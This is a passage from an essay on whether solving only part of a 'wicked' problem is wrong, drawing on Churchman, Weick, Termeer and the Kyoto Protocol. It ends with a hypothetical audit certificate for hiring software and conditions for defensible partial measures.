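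Feedback between the economy, culture and the state is much harder to supervise than feedback between banks. Supervisors can add up banks' losses and trace who owes what to whom because these are all amounts of money, but a fall in wages, a change in friendships and a smaller army have no common unit. Bank supervisors also learn from crises, which are sudden and obvious, while a gradual loss of human influence might never cause an obvious crisis. When bank supervision fails, a central bank can create money to stop a panic, but nobody has an equivalent way to restore human influence quickly.

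The parties also broadly agree about the aim in banking, since nearly everyone, including most bankers, wants to avoid a financial collapse. But people who would be content to let AI run more of society do not see a loss of human influence as a collapse, and they would question the need to supervise it.

Finally, the supervisor would need an institutional home. Central banks can act quickly because governments have given them a narrow task and considerable independence. A body that could intervene in the economy, culture and the state at once would have far broader powers, and citizens would have to trust it not to abuse those powers. This would be another shifted burden, heavier than any a bank supervisor has carried. A weaker body that could collect and publish figures from every ministry side by side, but not give orders, would carry less risk of abuse. It might have noticed that the government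 in the invented example no longer got its revenue from its citizens, but it would have had to rely on someone else to act.

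## Whether taming only a part is wrong

Supervisors who checked banks one at a time missed a danger that was building up across all of them. People who know that treating parts of a problem separately can hide harm, and do it anyway, may be acting immorally. Churchman (1967) made this charge in *Wicked Problems*, a two-page editorial in *Management Science* aimed at the journal's many readers who used mathematical models to advise managers.

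### Churchman's argument

Churchman wrote that management scientists often dealt with a wicked problem by carving off a piece, finding a rational and feasible solution to it, and leaving the rest to someone else, "presumably a manager". In his view they had tamed only the growl, and the beast was as dangerous as before but "no longer shows its teeth before it bites".

Suppose a management scientist improves the schedule of a hospital's operating theatres, cutting their idle time from 20% to 5%. The hospital's worst problem is a shortage of nurses on the wards, but the director is so impressed by the schedule that she stops asking for more nurses.

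Churchman's argument has four steps:

1. Solving a piece of a wicked problem leaves the rest as dangerous as it was.
2. People who see the solution come to believe that the whole problem is under control.
3. Leading people to believe something false is deception, which is especially serious if they come to think that something dangerous is safe.
4. Whoever tames a part of a wicked problem but not the whole therefore does wrong.

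Churchman expected many management scientists to find this ridiculous, because their teachers had told them to tackle only feasible problems, and nobody can feasibly tame the whole of a wicked one. He replied that no teacher could say what "feasible" means, since that is itself a wicked problem. This reply doesn't help the hospital, because even without an exact definition of "feasible", it is clear that one person can fix a schedule but not a health system. Taken literally, his principle would forbid improving the schedule.

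Churchman took more seriously the reply that a management scientist could be honest and tell the director that the schedule does nothing for the wards. He still thought this too weak, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection can outweigh a spoken warning by suggesting that somebody has dealt with most of the problem. He added that any con artist knows how to deceive people while being completely frank.

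Churchman ended less severely than he began, describing a moral problem for the whole profession rather than issuing a reprimand. He asked how far its members must go to inform managers about what remains untamed. "Inform" could mean giving a disclaimer that protects the scientist legally, or trying to reach a "deep, mutual understanding" of the rest of the problem. Asking how far they must go would make little sense if partial work were always wrong.

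### Taming too early

In 1973, Rittel and Webber made the narrower charge that it is morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem "prematurely". This implies that there is a right time, but they did not say when it comes. That time cannot be when people finally understand the problem, because they also held that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation.

On one workable reading, taming is premature if people define the problem before hearing from those who would define it differently. Daviter warns that officials who tame a problem have to set their objectives and criteria early, so that everyone can argue about means instead of ends. In the hospital example, the director might have chosen to work on the operating theatres before speaking to any ward nurses. That would be a fault even if the schedule misled nobody, so the charge of prematurity covers cases that Churchman's does not.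 It is also easier to answer, since a few weeks of listening might be enough.

### The case for small wins

The psychologist Karl Weick argued almost the reverse of Churchman's principle in *Small Wins* (1984). He thought that people describe social problems on too large a scale to act on, and that they should deliberately make the problems smaller. He defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

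His reasoning rests partly on the limits to how much people can keep track of at once, and partly on the effects of anxiety, or what psychologists call arousal. Some arousal improves performance, but too much harms it, starting with difficult tasks. Very anxious people fall back on the habits they learned earliest and miss signs that a situation has changed. Telling people that a problem is grave therefore helps if they already know what to do, but makes them worse at working it out if they don't.

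Weick's best political example is William Ruckelshaus, who became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s with a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He found an 80-year-old law that let him act against cities for polluting water, and on the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five of them. Air pollution was more visible, but he left it for later. The suits brought quick progress and gave the new agency a reputation for competence.

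Small wins also survive interruptions. Weick borrows a fable about someone who loses count of a thousand sheets of paper whenever they are interrupted. With a single pile, an interruption can mean recounting up to 999 sheets. With stacks of 100, the most they would have to recount is 108 items: nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. With stacks of ten as well, it is 27. A change of government is a similar interruption, and a finished programme is more likely to survive it than a half-finished grand reform. But the fable assumes that the finished stacks stay undisturbed, and in a coupled system one piece can disturb another.

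Weick partly admits this. He says that people gain control over tangled problems by disconnecting the parts, and that a part stays manageable "until the larger system is reconnected". He also says that small wins rarely lead step by step to a goal. They are scattered, depend on opportunity and share only a general direction, and people fit them into an orderly story afterwards.

His evidence consists mostly of successes. He notes that the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, won 59 of 60 games against losing teams but only 29 of 55 against winning ones, and concludes that they became great by consistently doing the easy things. But a football league adds up a team's wins, and nobody does that for poverty. He also cites a study of DuPont's rayon factories, where minor technical changes produced over two thirds of the fall in costs. Ten to fifteen years after a major change, however,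 the minor improvements had almost stopped, so small wins may depend on large ones.

The deepest disagreement with Churchman is about reassurance. Weick wrote that people often can't solve problems "unless they think they aren't problems", and he accepted that his approach involves a little denial. Churchman thought that calm was the danger. They may both be right, because they were thinking of different people. The scientist working on the theatre schedule does better work without worrying about the entire health system. The director should keep worrying, because she decides what happens next, and trouble starts if she calms down too.

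### Whether small wins add up

Even if nobody is deceived, small wins might amount to very little. *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox* (Termeer and Dewulf, 2018) describes why this is hard to judge. An evaluator has to assess responses to a problem that has no solution, and more effort might always have produced a better response. Judging programmes against the whole problem discourages everyone because every programme fails, but judging a programme against its own target may make it look far more successful than it is.

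They propose that evaluators work in three steps. Evaluators first identify the small wins and judge their value. They then ask whether the right "propelling mechanisms" are working, meaning chains of events that reinforce themselves, as when a visible success attracts money and allies that make the next success easier. Finally, they make sure the results feed back into policy and start new small wins.

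Katrien Termeer, a professor of public administration at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, gave an example in an interview with the university's magazine, Resource (2026). The poultry farmer Ruud Zanders decided to treat his hens better and feed them only leftovers from other production. Farmers abroad have since taken up his idea. Under the framework, an evaluator would ask whether his farm had really changed how it keeps hens, what made others copy it, and whether governments had learned anything from it.

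Termeer says that administrators tell her the problems are too urgent for small steps, and that some fellow academics want her to attack the roots instead. She replies that no change can be deep, system-wide and fast all at once, although governments keep promising such changes within four years. She thinks small steps can have large effects if they go deep enough and someone steers the process well. She says this takes the courage to look the beast in the mouth, which is close to what Churchman wanted. Termeer and Dewulf list taming among the things their approach avoids. On this account, a small win differs from a tamed piece because people keep the whole problem in view while they work on the part.

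The evidence that small wins accumulate is mixed. Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken found in *Small wins for grand challenges* that mechanisms driven by local initiatives reinforce one another but are generally too weak to transform existing practices, because policy support is limited. Institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome. Small wins seem to accumulate when a government actively works to combine them.

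Churchman's side must therefore show that people do come to feel safe when part of a problem is solved, that warning them doesn't prevent this, and that their complacency does more harm than solving that part does good. Defenders of small wins must show that these wins lead to others and don't make the rest of the problem harder.

### The Kyoto Protocol

Climate policy offers a test, because two British academics accused governments of nearly everything Churchman feared. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Ten years later, Prins and Rayner argued in *The Wrong Trousers* that the protocol had failed because its designers had copied remedies from three tamer problems.

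| Earlier problem | What the designers borrowed | Why the earlier problem was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | A general convention, then a protocol with targets, and a scientific panel | A few companies made the gases and were confident of finding substitutes |
| Acid rain in the United States | Trade in permits to pollute | One gas, one industry and one legal system |
| Soviet and American nuclear weapons | Countable cuts on a timetable, which each side could verify | Two countries and one technology under direct government control |

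Greenhouse gases come from energy, farming, transport and much else, and there is no world government to enforce contracts between states. When the European Union set up its own permit market, governments gave their industries more permits than Europe's estimated total emissions, and the price fell from over 30 euros a tonne to 20 cents.

Prins and Rayner thought the protocol's most damaging legacy was perhaps the "illusion of effective action", which had tranquillised the public. This is the same worry as Churchman's about the growl, but Prins and Rayner's own history of the period counts against it. They describe climate change rising quickly to the top of the international agenda in 2006 and 2007, just after the protocol came into force, and they explain an earlier lull partly by other causes, such as campaigns on African poverty. So the public does not seem to have been tranquillised.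 Their evidence about governments is better. Germany gained a large surplus of credits when East German industry collapsed, which helped it meet its target without serious changes at home, and a government that has met its target is under less pressure to do more.

The economist John Quiggin answered a shorter version of their case, published in *Nature*. Writing as John Q (2007), in *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto*, he objected that they had asserted the protocol's failure without showing it. Nobody knew, he argued, what emissions would have been without the protocol, or what they would have been if the United States had ratified it and tried to meet its target. He also rejected their claim that including more than 170 countries had hurt the negotiations. In his view, the obstacle was that the largest emitters held incompatible positions, and they would have disagreed just as much in talks among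 20 countries.

In *Kyoto*, a letter to *Nature*, the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber accepted many of the criticisms and added that the protocol would have had a negligible effect on the climate even if it had worked. But he called it a "miserable precursor", said nobody had expected it to be more, and thought that abandoning it would stop policy from evolving. openDemocracy's *Still not time to ditch Kyoto* quotes the blogger Clive Bates, who similarly worried that the proposed alternatives would dissipate existing political commitment. In effect, Schellnhuber and Bates defended Kyoto as a small win.

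In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The 2015 Paris agreement was a treaty for all countries, as Schellnhuber wanted, but it let each country choose its own policies and promise to tighten them, which is closer to what Prins and Rayner had proposed.

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, agrees that the ozone problem was tame and climate change is wicked. Five chemical firms in four countries dominated production of the gases that damaged the ozone layer. He also describes how a partial measure led to a larger one. In 1977 the United States banned some uses of these gases, mainly in spray cans. American producers, who were likely to oppose regulation, now had a reason to want more of it, because they thought the ban gave their European competitors an unfair advantage. Their wish for equal rules became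 an important argument in the negotiations that led to the worldwide Montreal Protocol of 1987.

The Montreal Protocol also helped the climate, because the gases it controls trap heat. Prins and Rayner cite a finding that it may have done more to limit warming than Kyoto would have if every country had fully carried it out. Negotiators had solved a tame piece of the climate problem without presenting it as climate policy. Prins and Rayner accept partial measures and recommend using many at once, including energy research and adaptation to a warmer climate. They call this "silver buckshot" as opposed to a silver bullet. They object that governments treated one instrument as the answer to the whole problem.

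### Where Churchman's argument fails

Churchman's argument is weakest in claiming that partial taming leads people to believe the whole problem is under control. He wrote only that it "may deceive the innocent", but he concluded that "whoever" tames a part is wrong. Since partial taming may not deceive anyone, deception cannot make every case wrong.

Whether taming one part gives a false impression that the whole problem is solved depends largely on how noticeable the rest is. People in a smoggy American city could see that a lawsuit about sewage hadn't cleaned the air, and the hospital's nurses can complain to the director about problems that remain. A gradual loss of human influence is much harder to notice, so Churchman's warning applies more strongly to it than to most of the problems he knew. The warning is also stronger when the people who sell the solution profit from the false impression.

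His claim that the untamed part stays as dangerous as before is also only sometimes true. The spray-can ban made the rest of the ozone problem easier to solve. In other cases, taming one part makes the rest worse, as when a remedy for poverty leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The step from a false impression to wrongdoing is sounder. Someone who can foresee a dangerous misunderstanding and could easily prevent it is at fault for letting it happen. This holds even if deception requires an intention to mislead, as some would say, and an honest scientist has none.

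However, the argument leaves out the good done by solving part of a problem. It would have been indefensible to deny Robodebt's victims a check of their payslips because the check did nothing about the state's shrinking need for clerks. Taming a part is wrong when it predictably gives people a false sense of safety that does more harm than the solved part does good, and those responsible could have prevented this but did not.

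### Conditions for a defensible piece

Four conditions follow from these arguments. The first is that people who tame part of a problem should say which part they have left alone. Churchman doubted that a warning would be enough, but he never tested this. A government can do so by asking people who rely on the solution what they think it covers. If most of them answer wrongly, the government has not informed them, however clearly it worded the warning.

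Someone should also be responsible for the untamed part of the problem. Churchman's phrase "presumably a manager" shows how easily that responsibility falls to nobody. Whoever takes it on needs some power to act and a duty to report, or the appointment becomes another empty reassurance. For some untamed parts, such as the influence of AI on culture, no suitable person or body exists, and it is more honest to say so.

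Because the tamed part will reconnect with the larger system, somebody also has to monitor the links between the pieces. This requires collecting at least one measure from outside the tamed part, preferably through an organization that doesn't benefit from favorable results.

Finally, the step should be reversible, since the problem definition behind it is probably wrong in some way. Taming too early is less serious if the people officials ignored can reopen the question later. RAND's advice to check whether an organisation could put humans back in charge serves the same purpose.

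These conditions cost money, and opponents could use them to delay anything. A village filling a pothole needs none of them. They matter most when the solution is impressive, the unsolved part gets little attention, and mistakes are hard to correct. Kyoto met the last of these conditions fairly well, because its commitments ran out in 2012 and governments could replace them. It did badly on ownership, because it set no targets for China or India, whose emissions were rising fast.

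### An audit certificate for a hiring tool

Suppose a city lets employers display a certificate if an independent auditor finds that their hiring software has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group by race and sex. A hypothetical employer receives 8,000 applications a year, and its recruiters used to read 4,000 of them. Once it has the certificate, its lawyers worry less, the software ranks everyone, and the recruiters read only the top 400. Selection may well be fairer by race and sex, but recruiters now read a tenth as many applications, partly because of the certificate.

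To show what the audit left out, the auditor would write on the front of the certificate that the audit compared selection rates by race and sex, that nobody had checked whether the software finds people who can do the job, and that a person had read 400 of 8,000 applications. The city could show the certificate to 100 job seekers. If 70 of them thought it meant that a person would read their application, the city should rewrite the certificate and perhaps stop using the word "certified".

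Different people would need to take responsibility for the parts of the problem left untamed. The employer's head of hiring could be responsible for how many applications people read, and publish that number every year. The city's consumer department could look for applicants whom the same vendor's software rejects everywhere, if the council gave it the right to demand the vendor's data. Neither could take responsibility for what happens to workers' bargaining power as employers need fewer workers. The city should state that its certificate does not address this.

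The department would watch the links by comparing employers before and after they received certificates. If recruiters lost their jobs faster at certified firms than at similar firms without certificates, the certificate would probably be part of the cause. The city might then require a minimum number of human readings.

The certificate would expire after a year. The employer would also fill one vacancy in 20 without the software, which would keep its recruiters in practice and let it compare the people hired each way. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejected could not recover the lost time, but the employer could keep their applications and reconsider them if the next audit found a fault.

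Employers would dislike this. Some New York firms already don't publish their bias audits, and few would volunteer for a certificate that listed what had not been checked. The city could make the certificate compulsory for large employers, which would cause a political fight, or accept that few would apply. A rare certificate that people understand is better than a common one that reassures them about things nobody has checked.
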